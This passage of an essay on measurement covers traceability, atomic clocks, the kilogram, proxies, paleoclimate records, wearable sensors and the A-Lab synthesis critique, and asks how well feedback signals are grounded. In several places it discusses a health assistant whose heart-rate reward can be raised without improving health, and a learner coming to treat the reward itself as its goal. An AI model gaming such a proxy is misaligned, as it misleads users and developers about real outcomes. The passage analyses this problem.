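Metrologists answer this question with traceability. The International Vocabulary of Metrology defines a measurement result as traceable if it can be related to a reference through a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty". A manufacturer's "accurate to 0.1°C" sticker doesn't establish traceability, because it doesn't show what the thermometer was compared with.

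In a hypothetical calibration chain, a national measurement institute calibrates a platinum thermometer for a commercial laboratory. The laboratory uses it to calibrate a hospital's reference thermometer, and a hospital technician uses that to calibrate the ward thermometers. Each step has a standard uncertainty, the typical size of the error it might add, expressed as a standard deviation.

| Link | Standard uncertainty (°C) | Squared |
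|---|---|---|
| Institute to laboratory | 0.005 | 0.000025 |
| Laboratory to hospital | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Hospital to ward | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Sum of squares | | 0.010425 |
| Square root of the sum | 0.102 | |

The method comes from the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, which international bodies first published in 1993. Such a list of contributions is called an uncertainty budget. Here, almost all of the uncertainty comes from the last link, the hospital's own step. Halving the hospital's 0.1 would reduce the total from 0.102 to about 0.054, while halving the national institute's contribution would leave the total at 0.102. People often report a range of plus or minus twice the standard uncertainty, here about 0.2 degrees, which should contain the value roughly 95% of the time.

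The arithmetic needs several assumptions. One is that the errors simply add, so that an error of 0.01 at any link shifts the final temperature by 0.01. For other measurements, the guide multiplies each uncertainty by how strongly it affects the result. The area of the sheet of paper is length times width, so its uncertainty is

√((width × u_length)² + (length × u_width)²)

With an uncertainty of 0.05 centimetres on each side, this gives about 1.8 square centimetres. This version is an approximation that works when the uncertainties are small enough that the relation is nearly a straight line over their range.

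The errors must also be independent. If the laboratory and the hospital use the same brand of water bath, with the same warm spot, their errors will tend to go in the same direction. In the worst case, all three errors always go in the same direction, and the uncertainties add directly to 0.125. The 95% figure also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, which is usually close to a bell curve.

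The most demanding assumption is that the budget leaves nothing important out. If a nurse drops the ward thermometer and it now reads half a degree high, the certificate will still show 0.102. In *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept*, Phillips, Estler and colleagues emphasise the conditions under which calibration results are valid, and a calibration from before the fall is no longer valid. Experts can leave things out too. In 1941 the American physicist Raymond Birge combined the best measurements of the speed of light, which agreed well with one another, and arrived at 299,776 kilometres per second, with an uncertainty of 4. The value is now known to be 299,792, so his error was four times the uncertainty he had estimated.

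The meaning of "uncertainty" has also changed. In the older "error approach", uncertainty estimates how far the result is from the one true value. Nobody can look up the true value to check the error, so the guide defines uncertainty in terms of the spread of values that people can reasonably attribute to the measurand given what they know. Mari and Giordani point out that the formula for combining uncertainties is the same under both definitions.

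Part of this spread may come from the definition of the measurand, and no instrument can remove that part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Paul Teller argues that the speed of sound in air has no single value until someone specifies the air's temperature, pressure and composition, and that no specification is ever complete. This hardly matters when people only need an answer in metres per second, but it does matter if they have defined the wrong quantity. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) finds this fault in the labels of medical machine learning.

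A traceability chain would have revealed the error in the mountain town whose thermometers all showed 40 degrees when the temperature was 38. One comparison with a thermometer from outside the town would have been enough, provided that thermometer was right. So we still need to know what the national institute compares its own instruments with.

### The caesium second

The chain starts with a measurement standard, an object or procedure meant to physically satisfy the written definition of a quantity. Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine quotes the vocabulary's definition of such a standard as a "realization of the definition of a given quantity", with a stated value and uncertainty.

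The second is defined using caesium-133 atoms, which switch between two energy states when they absorb microwaves of just the right frequency. Since 1967 the second has been the duration of 9,192,631,770 cycles of that radiation. The definition applies to an unperturbed atom, and *Caesium Seconds* (2020), a page from a philosophy course, points out that no laboratory has one. The atom would have to be alone, at rest and at absolute zero, and taking a reading from it would disturb it.

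In a caesium fountain clock, lasers cool a cloud of atoms almost to a standstill and toss it upwards through a cavity full of microwaves. The atoms fall back through the cavity, and a detector counts how many have switched state. A feedback loop tunes the microwaves until the count is as high as possible. The resulting frequency still differs slightly from that of an undisturbed atom. Europa Star's *The Mysteries of Time* lists effects that the Swiss metrology institute has to allow for, including thermal radiation from the walls, the motion of the atoms and the difference in gravity between the top and bottom of the clock.

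The correction for gravity depends heavily on theory. According to general relativity, a clock a kilometre above sea level runs faster than one at sea level by about 1.1 parts in 10¹³, or 9 nanoseconds a day. Physics World puts the accuracy of the best caesium fountain clocks at one part in 10¹⁶, about a thousand times finer than that difference. Two perfect fountain clocks, one in the mountains and one on the coast, would therefore disagree. Metrologists use general relativity to calculate what each would have shown at sea level, then compare those figures.

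The best clocks differ from the rest in how well people understand them. Germany's metrology institute, PTB, says in *Realisation of the SI second* that the factors determining a primary clock's rate are known well enough to estimate its uncertainty on a sound basis. A hydrogen maser may tick more evenly from one hour to the next than a primary clock such as a caesium fountain. But nobody can calculate from theory how far the maser's frequency is from the ideal, so it has to be calibrated against something else.

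Idealisation helps make clocks accurate, even though Tal (2013), in *A Model-Based Epistemology of Measurement*, describes idealisations as intentional distortions that appear to threaten accuracy. Laboratories have different walls, altitudes and magnetic fields, but they all correct their clocks towards the same imaginary atom, the one in the definition of the second. Because they can't check the corrections against the atom itself, they can only check whether clocks of different designs agree, once corrected, to within the uncertainties their builders claim.

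Caesium is no longer the best atom available for clocks. *The Hyperfine Transition for the Definition of the Second* (Arias and Petit, 2019) reports that clocks working at optical wavelengths have reached uncertainties of about 10⁻¹⁸. Physicists can compare two of these clocks with each other to that precision. But because caesium defines the second, they can't state either clock's frequency in cycles per second any better than caesium allows. In *Special Session*, Dimarcq, who presides over the international committee on time, gives 2030 as the target for a new definition.

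### A metal cylinder and a constant

Until 2019 the top of the chain for mass was a physical object, a platinum-iridium cylinder in a vault outside Paris. Its mass was exactly one kilogram by definition. National institutes had copies, and about once every forty years the custodians took out the original and weighed the copies against it.

Over a century, many of the copies became heavier relative to the original, typically by about 50 micrograms, or 5 parts in 100 million. Weighing can't reveal whether the copies gained mass or the original lost it. Under the definition, however, the original couldn't lose mass. If a few micrograms of metal had rubbed off, every other object's mass in kilograms would have risen slightly, even though those objects hadn't changed. *Reference Materials* (Mulvin, 2016), a history of standards, includes the protocols for looking after the cylinder. The official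 interpretation eventually specified the cylinder's mass just after washing by a particular method. Dirt could then make the standard wrong, but only because metrologists had changed their account of what the standard was.

The new definition fixes the Planck constant, h, a number from quantum physics, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ in units of kilograms, metres and seconds. To get from there to a lump of metal, many institutes use a Kibble balance. A coil hangs in a magnetic field, and the operators send a current I through it until the magnetic force holds up a mass m against gravity, g. The force depends on the strength of the field and the length of wire, which are hard to measure well. So they then remove the mass, move the coil through the same field at speed v and measure the voltage U that this produces. The two awkward factors are the same in both steps and cancel, which leaves

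m × g × v = U × I

Quantum effects in superconductors and in very thin conducting layers let physicists write the electrical side of the equation as a product of known frequencies and the Planck constant, h. Since h is now fixed, they can solve for the mass, m.

Before 2019, laboratories used the Kibble balance to measure h, by loading it with a mass they had traced back to the cylinder. An operator could have obtained identical readings in 2018 and 2020 and reported a value of h in the first year and a mass in the second. Boge (2025), in *Models*, argues that people may perform exactly the same actions in the laboratory but conceive of them entirely differently because they have adopted different models. He takes this to show that models are tools for thinking rather than measuring instruments, and disagrees with Boumans, who holds that some economic models do work as instruments. On either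 view, the Kibble balance gives no mass without the theory of its electrical parts.

The cylinder is now an ordinary object that someone can weigh and find to be a little more or less than a kilogram. The quantum theory of the Kibble balance can be checked in ways that the cylinder never was. Metrologists can also realise the kilogram by counting the atoms in an almost perfect sphere of silicon, which involves quite different physics. If the theory were slightly wrong, the balances and the spheres would probably disagree. Early comparisons showed more scatter than metrologists wanted, and national institutes at first agreed on a consensus value for the kilogram instead of each relying on its own apparatus.

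Every link in the chain from the hospital ward upwards involves a description as well as the world. At the top is a definition, together with the theory that people need to build something that satisfies it. This is true of temperature too, since the definition of its unit now fixes another constant. Measurement still depends on the world, however. Luca Mari, in *Measurement*, insists that a calculation with pen and paper isn't a measurement, even if it gives the right answer. Someone who multiplies a speed by a duration has measured the distance of a journey only if they obtained both values from the actual journey. Each link is a comparison between physical things, and its result can differ from what anyone expected. But a comparison gives only a relation, for instance that one thermometer reads 0.2 above another. People need the rest of the chain to turn that relation into a temperature.

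### Keeping universal time

Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of legal time in most countries, is computed from the readings of hundreds of atomic clocks, which national laboratories send to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris. The bureau takes a weighted average, in which the more predictable clocks count for more, and adjusts the average's rate to match the best caesium fountains. It then tells each laboratory how far its clocks were from UTC. *Following the Path of the Martyrs* gives the example of 26 September 2024, when the clocks of the United States Naval Observatory differed from UTC by 1.6 nanoseconds.

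The weighting looks circular because the bureau judges clocks by how well they keep to the average, and the average depends on the clocks. If one clock had all the weight, it would match the average perfectly, however badly it ran, because it would be the average. The bureau therefore limits the weight any one clock can have, though physics doesn't determine what that limit should be.

Philosophers disagree about why the result is so stable. A conventionalist would say that metrologists chose a rule for what counts as equal intervals, and that clocks follow it because of regularities in nature. Some sociologists of science give most of the credit to the metrologists, who keep adjusting, reweighting and discarding clocks until the network agrees. In a 2016 article on the standardisation of time, Tal rejected both explanations. He argued that metrologists decide which clocks to use and how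 to model them, but also discover differences between clocks that their models didn't predict, and then revise the models. On his view, nobody can separate nature's contribution to the stability from people's.

His reasoning is easiest to see if we try to separate nature's share from the human share. We can't measure nature's share by asking how stable the clocks would be without corrections, because a stable clock ticks at equal intervals, and the standard that determines which intervals are equal already includes the corrections. To find the human share, we might ask how much agreement a committee could produce with any clocks, however erratic. It couldn't produce much, because erratic clocks would drift apart again after every correction.

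It seems right that we can't say what fraction of the stability comes from the atoms, but this concedes less to the sociologists than it sounds, because we can say what would happen without the atoms. If the bureau kept all its rules but replaced the atomic clocks with quartz wristwatches, agreement would get enormously worse. We don't need a definition of the second to see this, since anyone can put two watches side by side and see them drift apart. Arias and Petit report that the accuracy of the second has improved by eight orders of magnitude since it was defined astronomically, and better committees can't account for most of that improvement.

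A more radical objection is that keeping Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) isn't measurement. Members of an orchestra tune to the same note so that they can play together, not to measure the true pitch of A, and laboratories may be doing the same with their clocks. Tal lends this objection some support. In a footnote quoted in *Caesium Seconds*, he says that UTC is "an abstract artefact in its own right" which metrologists try to stabilise, rather than an estimate of anything mind-independent. If nothing could make UTC wrong, it is hard to see what metrologists could be measuring.

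A recent decision about leap seconds also supports the objection. Explaining Science's *The Quiet Demise of the Leap Second* (2026) reports that the Earth's rotation is slightly irregular and that, averaged over the last 20 years, a solar day has lasted about 0.6 milliseconds more than 24 hours. At that rate, clocks and the sun drift apart by a second every four or five years. Since 1972 metrologists had kept the gap below 0.9 seconds by adding 27 leap seconds. On 15 October 2026 the General Conference on Weights and Measures voted to stop. *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒* (Luo, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says that UTC will run without leap seconds from 20 May 2027 and that the permitted gap will be 3,600 seconds. The change was made for practical reasons, not because anyone had discovered that UTC was wrong about the time. Leap seconds disrupt transport, energy and telecommunications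 systems, and changes in the Earth's rotation had raised the prospect of the first negative leap second, which no system had ever handled.

But the objection is right about only part of the work. A vote can settle matters of coordination, such as what to call a given moment and whether noon should stay close to the middle of the day. The length of a second is also partly a matter of decision, since people chose to define it using caesium. Given that choice, though, the average of the clocks can still run too fast or too slow compared with the fountains, and the bureau has to find out which. Similarly, the conference could vote to raise the limit on the gap between UTC and the Earth's rotation from 0.9 seconds to an hour, but astronomers would still have to measure the gap itself.

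## What separates a measurement from a proxy?

Most people would call resting heart rate a proxy for health, but few would call a wristband's reading a proxy for heart rate, even though the wristband detects only light coming back from the skin. In his article on medical machine learning, Tal considers two senses of the word. In the wide sense, a proxy is any operationalisation, meaning any accessible stand-in for a variable that can't be observed directly. Every measurement then involves a proxy, because the stand-in is never identical to the variable. In the narrow sense, which Tal prefers, a proxy is a different kind of property from the target, as when the cost of a patient's care stands in for how ill the patient is.

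### Two senses of "proxy"

The wide sense is consistent, and under it we still have to ask how far a signal is from its target, even when the signal comes from an atomic clock. But it puts the clock in the same category as a hospital bill, and Tal objects that this hides a practical difference. A developer who has trained on cost can switch to a better label, such as a diagnosis. Switching labels doesn't solve the problem when the stand-in is already the right kind of property. Suppose doctors want to know which patients would die if they all got the same care. Death records are the right kind of data, but even perfect records show only who died under the care each patient actually got. No hospital has records of who would have died under equal care. The atomic clock has the same problem, because no laboratory has an undisturbed caesium atom.

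The narrow sense preserves this difference but depends on what counts as the same kind of property. The height of a mercury column is a length, not a temperature, yet people don't call a thermometer a proxy, because somebody has worked out how to convert that length into a temperature. If someone worked out equally well how a hospital bill depends on illness, insurance and local prices, they could convert the bill into an estimate of illness, with an uncertainty. A difference in kind seems to matter mainly because it often means that nobody has worked out the conversion.

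Tal's example of a kitchen scale supports the same conclusion. The definition of the kilogram involves the Planck constant, but the maker calibrates the scale with a metal weight, the last in a long chain of stand-ins. Tal thinks such a chain succeeds when the relations between its links are stable and well enough known, even though the links aren't identical. This leaves open what sort of relation people need to know about.

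### Correlation with the target

The least demanding criterion is that a signal must rise and fall with its target. It is useful because people can apply it before they understand why the two are connected. In 2002, geochemists measured the proportions of certain molecules from microbial membranes in modern seabed mud and found that they correlated with the temperature of the sea surface above. They proposed using a ratio of these molecules, known as TEX86, to estimate the temperature of ancient oceans.

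*Does a proxy measure up?* (Boudinot and Wilson, 2020) describes the problems that followed. The microbes mostly live well below the surface, where the correlation was weaker, and different studies produced different formulas for converting the ratio into a temperature. Laboratory cultures then showed that the ratio also depends on nutrients, energy demands and the microbes' growth phase. In most modern seas, the rate at which the microbes process ammonia varies with temperature, so the formula works reasonably well. That may not have been true in ancient seas, where a change in the ratio could have had nothing to do with temperature.

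A good instrument can also have a poor correlation with its target. Suppose a thermometer has a typical error of 1 degree. Outdoors, where temperatures typically vary by 10 degrees around their average, the correlation between its readings and the true temperature is

10 / √(10² + 1²) ≈ 0.995

In a room where the temperature typically varies by only half a degree, it is

0.5 / √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 0.45

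The thermometer is equally accurate in both places. The correlation differs because it also depends on how much the target happens to vary.

### Causation by the target

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, define a psychological test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the results. They proposed this causal definition in opposition to the prevailing theory of test validity, which they thought emphasised correlation, meaning and evidence at the expense of what the test refers to. An ordinary mercury thermometer clearly meets the definition, because warming the mercury makes it expand. To apply the definition to TEX86, researchers have to find out what makes the microbes change their membranes, which is the right thing to investigate.

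The causal definition of validity requires only that the target be a cause of the signal, and most signals have several causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that a column of mercury in a tube can respond to both temperature and atmospheric pressure, and that people can use it to measure either. Heart rate is a valid measure of cardiovascular health by this definition because getting fitter slows the heart, even though a beta blocker slows it too. A valid signal can therefore still mislead someone about a particular case.

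*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* argues that a causal claim about differences between people doesn't automatically apply to any one person. Differences in fitness may explain why one user's heart beats more slowly than another's, but it takes separate evidence to show that a fall in one user's heart rate came from a change in that user's fitness. The assistant's reward relies on this second claim.

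Good evidence doesn't have to be caused by its target either. The physician who rejects the beta blocker in advance is predicting the drug's effects, so those effects can't have caused the prediction.

### A known model of error

Boudinot and Wilson's own proposal concerns the other causes. They call these confounding causal factors, and they distinguish measurements by how people deal with them. One of their examples is the shells of small sea creatures, which contain two forms of oxygen, a lighter and a heavier one. Shells that form in colder water contain more of the heavy form. In 1948 the chemist Harold Urey calculated that the difference between 0 and 25 degrees was 4.4 parts per thousand. But the shell's oxygen comes from seawater, whose own composition varies. If a researcher is wrong about the water by 1 part per thousand, the temperature will be wrong by

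25 / 4.4 ≈ 5.7 degrees

Sometimes researchers can determine the water's composition independently, such as by estimating the temperature from the magnesium in the shells and then solving for the water. For a sea of 100 million years ago, they may have to infer it, perhaps by assuming that all ice-free oceans had similar water. For TEX86, nobody has a formula that includes the other causes. Boudinot and Wilson place these cases on a spectrum, on which uncertainty grows as people know less about what else affected the signal. Controlled measurements are at the least uncertain end. An ordinary thermometer, for example, is built to keep the other known causes out.

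Regnault's experiments complicate that last example, because the glass that keeps out changes in air pressure also expands when heated. Boudinot and Wilson can accept this, since they say that a thermometer would stop counting as a controlled measurement if someone discovered a new factor that affected it, until a manufacturer found a way to remove that factor. Whether something is a controlled measurement therefore depends partly on what people know, so it can change even if the instrument doesn't.

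This criterion works best where people can vary the disturbance. In a caesium clock, collisions between atoms shift the frequency. Physicists can't run the clock with no atoms, but they can run it at several densities and calculate what the frequency would be at zero density. They then include the uncertainty of that calculation in the clock's total uncertainty.

But we can understand a measurement's error very well and still be measuring the wrong thing. The wristband's maker may know exactly how skin tone, sweat and arm movements affect the reading, and guarantee that the heart rate is accurate to within two beats per minute. That guarantee doesn't cover how well heart rate indicates good health.

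Traceability has the same limitation. A documented chain of calibrations shows that the wristband's beats per minute are the same unit as other devices', which matters if a hospital wants to combine data from several brands. But the chain would be just as complete for a user on beta blockers, which slow the heart. Researchers can also learn things without such a chain. Regnault showed that mercury thermometers gave different readings from one another long before there was an international system to trace them to.

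### Stability under intervention

Heart rate fails as a signal in the beta blocker case because someone changes it by a new route. This suggests requiring that the link between signal and target hold when people intervene. A thermometer in a bath meets this requirement well, because its reading follows the water's temperature whether someone heats the water with gas, electricity or sunlight. The requirement matters especially for feedback signals, because a learner's actions are interventions and training favours whichever actions raise the signal.

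The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* recounts the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of a link that fails. If only people ring doorbells in a neighbourhood, a ringing bell indicates that somebody is at the door. If the residents start making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels will ring them too, and the sound will no longer indicate a visitor. Nobody could have predicted this from the earlier correlation, even though it had been perfect for years.

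No instrument's reading stays linked to what it measures under every intervention. Holding a match to a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. The thermometer is still a good instrument in a room where nobody does that, so a requirement that the link survive interventions has to specify which ones. It also can't require anyone to carry them out, because astronomers measure the distances of stars without being able to move one. They use a theory of light to work out what they would have seen if the star had been farther away, and they test the theory on things they can move.

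### Van Fraassen's empirical grounding

The remaining candidate is the standard van Fraassen found in Perrin's work, which requires that measurement can determine every significant quantity in a theory and that different methods give the same value. In 2012 he set it out as a general criterion of empirical grounding. Avogadro's constant meets it, but Laplace's caloric doesn't. In *Let's Take the Metaphysical Bull by the Horns*, van Fraassen says classical physics fails too, because it treats lengths and durations as the same for everyone, while moving rods and clocks give different values.

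This is the only criterion on the list that includes the word "grounding", and it is stricter than Silver and Sutton's definition, which only requires a signal to arise from the environment. For the health assistant, it would require a theory of cardiovascular fitness that relates several signals to one another. Suppose the theory lets a physician estimate fitness from either resting heart rate or stair-climbing speed. If the user takes up running, both estimates should improve. If the user takes a beta blocker, the estimate from heart rate rises while the estimate from stair climbing falls. This disagreement shows that something is wrong, even if nobody knows about the drug.

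But the criterion applies to theories, and a developer may not have a theory. Physicists can write equations connecting the charge of an electron to Avogadro's constant, but nobody has comparable equations for health as a whole. Even a quantity that meets the criterion, such as heart rate, may not be what people want to know.

### What a frog's signal is about

We can apply each of these criteria only if we know what the signal's target is. Philosophers of mind have found this hard to settle even for a frog. When a fly passes, cells in the frog's brain fire and it darts out its tongue. The firing correlates with the fly, but also with the light reflected from the fly and the pattern on the frog's retina. The distality problem is to explain why the firing should be about the distant object rather than the light or the retinal pattern. A related problem is whether the firing is about a fly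 or just about something small, dark and moving, since the frog will snap at anything like that. The answer determines what counts as an error. A frog that snaps at a drifting speck of dirt has made a mistake if its signal means "fly", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

Dretske's answer was that a state represents whatever it has the biological function of indicating, even when it fails to do so. He saw a difficulty with certain ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards mud with little oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to their death. If the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, they have failed. But we could equally say their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly.

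Karen Neander refined the idea by arguing that the frog's visual system evolved to respond to light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. On her account, the visual signal therefore represents something outside the eye, but only as "something small, dark and moving". The visual system can't detect whether a thing is nutritious, so evolution can't have selected it for doing so.

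Ruth Millikan looks instead at the system that uses the signal. The frog's feeding system helped its ancestors survive only when there was food where they snapped, so she concludes that the signal means "frog food". Her critics reply that the ancestors also needed light to reach their eyes, and it isn't clear that her theory keeps this out of the signal's meaning. Paul Pietroski objects with a story about imaginary animals called kimu, which enjoy the sight of red. Each morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the signal that sends them uphill means "no predators here". But the kimu would also go to a red flag planted among the predators, and Pietroski thinks it is much more natural to say that the signal means "red".

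Jerry Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory tries to explain what a signal is about without appealing to functions. Suppose both dogs and foxes can set off someone's "dog" signal, but foxes do so only because people mistake them for dogs. The link with foxes then depends on the link with dogs, but not vice versa. On Fodor's theory, the signal is about the cause on which the others depend, which here is dogs. The theory gives the wrong answer, however, if dogs set off the signal only by producing a certain pattern on the retina. The link with dogs then depends on the link with the pattern, so the theory implies that the signal is about the pattern. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a consensus that none of the many proposals is convincing, then offers its own solution.

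The assistant's reward comes from a similar chain of causes. Advice changes the user's habits, which change their health, which affects the heart. The heart changes the light at the sensor, and a program turns the light into a number. Dretske's approach suggests that the reward is about health, because the developer chose it to track health. Millikan's answer depends on whose needs we consider, since the user needs better health but the training update works equally well on any number. Fodor's approach favours causes nearer the number. Breaking the link between the heart and the number would also break the link between health and the number, whereas a drug could break the link between health and the heart while the wristband still tracked the heart.

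Unlike philosophers studying frogs, developers can say what they want the signal to be about. But saying so doesn't change the numbers used in training. As long as all the links from the user's health to the stored number change together, the rewards are the same whichever link the developer had in mind. Some researchers argue that a learner may come to treat the reward itself as its goal. The evidence is also better for links closer to the stored number. An error anywhere in the chain affects what we can conclude about the user's health, but only some of those errors affect what we can conclude about heart rate.

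### A tree-ring record of past temperature

Climate scientists face all of these difficulties when they estimate temperatures from before thermometers existed. Much of their evidence comes from tree rings. For example, *Arctic amplification modulated by Atlantic Multidecadal Oscillation and greenhouse forcing* used 396 records, 370 of them from trees. In cold regions, trees tend to grow more in warm summers. Researchers compare rings with thermometer readings for the years that have both, then use the relation to estimate earlier temperatures.

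Suppose that for some imaginary pines the relation is

ring width in millimetres = 0.2 + 0.08 × summer temperature

A ring 1.16 millimetres wide then indicates a summer of 12 degrees. If rings typically differ from the line by 0.1 millimetres, the estimate is off by about 0.1 / 0.08, or 1.25 degrees. Averaging many trees reduces this error as long as their errors are independent. But if a drought makes every ring 0.16 millimetres narrower, averaging the whole forest still gives an estimate 2 degrees too low.

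| Criterion | Tree rings as a record of summer temperature |
|---|---|
| Correlation | Good at selected sites, in years with thermometers |
| Causation | Yes, but rain and other factors also affect growth |
| Known model of error | Partial |
| Traceability | For the ring widths and modern thermometers, but not for medieval summers |
| Stability under intervention | Uncertain, with failures at some sites |
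| Empirical grounding | Partial, through agreement with other kinds of record |

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because those 396 records come from a collection limited to records that researchers had already found to vary with regional temperature. Researchers can guard against this by holding some years back for checking. *A reconstruction of global hydroclimate and dynamical variables over the Common Era* fitted records to temperatures from 1920 to 2000 and reserved 1871 to 1919 for this purpose. But *A pseudoproxy emulation of the PAGES 2k database* warns that such checks tend to underestimate how much reconstructions diverge in earlier centuries. Comparing reconstructions of those centuries can show whether they converge, but not how close they are to the true climate.

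The error model is incomplete in ways that matter most for unusual years. *Beyond the hockey stick* notes that tree rings reflect both rain and temperature, that a record stops responding beyond certain limits, and that rings may not capture the largest volcanic coolings. McClelland, Halevy and colleagues (2021) say in *Statistical Uncertainty in Paleoclimate Proxy Reconstructions* that researchers often underestimate the uncertainties, which can make two records seem to conflict when they don't.

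Researchers can't experimentally test how medieval trees responded to temperature, so they have to assume that the relation between temperature and growth was the same then as now. At some northern sites, that relation did not hold even in the later twentieth century, when growth stopped keeping up with rising temperatures. Climatologists call this the divergence problem.

### A matter of degree

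Tree rings are far better evidence of a tree's age than of summer temperatures, and they are weaker still as evidence of how cold it got after a huge volcanic eruption. Trees usually add one ring a year, though they add none in some very bad seasons, so someone who counts 300 rings can be confident that the tree lived for about 300 years.

Grounding is therefore best understood as a relation among a signal, a target, a model of error and a range of conditions. A complete claim might be that the width of a single ring from these pines gives the summer temperature to within about 2.5 degrees, 95% of the time, in summers no drier than those since 1920. A signal is better grounded if its uncertainty is smaller or its range of conditions is wider, but two signals can't always be ranked. One that is precise in ordinary conditions and useless elsewhere is neither better nor worse grounded overall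 than one that is roughly accurate everywhere.

One could object that treating groundedness as a matter of degree makes the word "grounded" nearly useless. Silver and Sutton want to separate signals that can take AI beyond human judgement from signals that can't, and a difference of degree doesn't separate them. The physician's opinion is then grounded to some extent, as is almost any other signal, so a developer who is attached to a convenient signal can always say that it is grounded enough.

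A signal isn't grounded with respect to a target if it leaves people as uncertain about the target as they were without it, as a horoscope does for blood pressure. Above that minimum, where to draw the line depends on what people need the signal for. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) require good reason to expect that measured values are right "within acceptable bounds of accuracy", and an error that is acceptable in an oven thermometer would be dangerous in one used on a patient with a fever. So grounded signals aren't a separate class, as the objection holds, but people can still compare two signals for the same purpose. To find out whether the physician or the wristband is better at spotting harmful advice, researchers could follow a group of patients and count how often each was wrong.

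## Do physical sensors report the world directly?

Physical sensors do not report the world directly, although their readings look less like opinions than any other feedback signal does. A wristband picks up a pulse whether or not anyone expected one, but several steps separate the heartbeat from the number that a learner trains on. Each step relies on an assumption about what the previous result means, and a better sensor helps only with the first few steps.

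### From a heartbeat to a health score

*The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* (2026), a philosophical preprint, describes four gaps between a person and what a computer concludes about them. It is mainly about employers who infer staff engagement from emails and device logs, but the same gaps apply to the wristband.

The recording gap separates an event from its digital record. The wristband's detector turns light returning from the skin into an electric current, and a chip stores the current's strength as a number, perhaps 25 times a second. A loose strap also changes the light, and the wristband stores nothing while it charges.

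The representation gap is the difference between the record and the form in which a program uses it. The program smooths the stored numbers and measures the time between bumps. Bumps 0.92 seconds apart give 60 / 0.92, or about 65 beats per minute, provided they come from heartbeats and not from the user's arm swinging while walking. The program also needs a rule for what counts as resting. One maker might average the readings from when the user is awake and still, while another takes the lowest reading of the night. If a user's heart beats 66 times a minute on the sofa and 54 in deep sleep, these rules will give resting heart rates 12 beats per minute apart even if both wristbands are accurate, which is three times the improvement that earned the health assistant its reward for recommending the gym.

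The proxy-label gap is the difference between the target, here health, and what developers train on instead, here resting heart rate. The beta blocker is an example because it can lower resting heart rate without improving health. Finally, the interpretation gap is the difference between what a system's results show and what people claim based on them. If users' resting heart rates fall by 4 beats per minute on average, the developer can claim that the assistant lowers resting heart rate, but would need more evidence to advertise that it improves health.

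Traceable calibration can narrow the first two gaps but not the last two. The preprint also argues that accurate predictions at the end of the chain can't make up for an unjustified step earlier. In its example, an employee who answers messages slowly may be unmotivated, overworked, ill, concentrating hard or in another time zone.

A physical sensor's output can even depend on human labels. Suppose an employer replaces a questionnaire about engagement with constant monitoring because behaviour seems more objective than answers. If the monitoring program learned to recognise engagement from questionnaire scores, the employer has collected far more personal data but still depends on questionnaire answers. A wristband's stress score would have a similar dependence if its maker had trained it on users' own reports of stress.

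### A-Lab's X-ray patterns

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tries to make inorganic compounds that computers predict to be stable. Robot arms mix powders, heat them in a furnace and place the result in an X-ray machine. In 2023 its builders reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%, according to Chemistry World (2024).

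The X-rays reveal how the atoms in a crystal are spaced. Layers of atoms reflect X-rays strongly only at angles where the waves from successive layers line up, which happens when

wavelength = 2 × layer spacing × sin(angle)

The usual copper source emits X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Layers 4.2 ångströms apart therefore reflect them at about 10.6 degrees, which chemists record as double the angle, 21.1 degrees. A scan gives peaks at different angles, and chemists infer which crystals could have produced them.

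At A-Lab, software interpreted the X-ray patterns. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how a neural network trained on simulated patterns proposed which compounds were in the powder. The network ran in 100 versions, each with a random half of its connections switched off, and the software used the most frequent answer. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, then adjusted a calculated pattern to match the measured one as closely as possible. This technique, Rietveld refinement, also estimates each compound's share of the powder by weight. A-Lab counted a success if the target's share was more than half. Otherwise, a planning algorithm used the result to choose another recipe. The feedback signal was therefore an estimated share, which depended on the software's choice of reference crystals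 as well as on the X-rays.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the published patterns and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Of the 36 compounds they counted as claimed full successes, 35 had at least one of these problems, and many had two or three:

| Problem | Compounds affected |
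|---|---|
| Very poor fit between calculated and measured patterns | 18 |
| Fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| Compound already known | 3 |

One of the 36 was a magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄, which the team obtained after regrinding the powder by hand. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel atoms alternate in a regular arrangement, which would produce a peak near 21.1 degrees. The measured pattern has no peak there. It fits a family of materials that chemists have studied for years, in which the two metals occupy the same positions at random. The size of the repeating unit even gives the proportions. It is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 in pure nickel oxide and 4.203 in the sample, so nickel's share of the metal atoms is about

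(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

This matches the one in four in the formula. The powder contained the right ingredients in the right amounts, and the X-ray machine worked properly, but the atoms weren't arranged as predicted.

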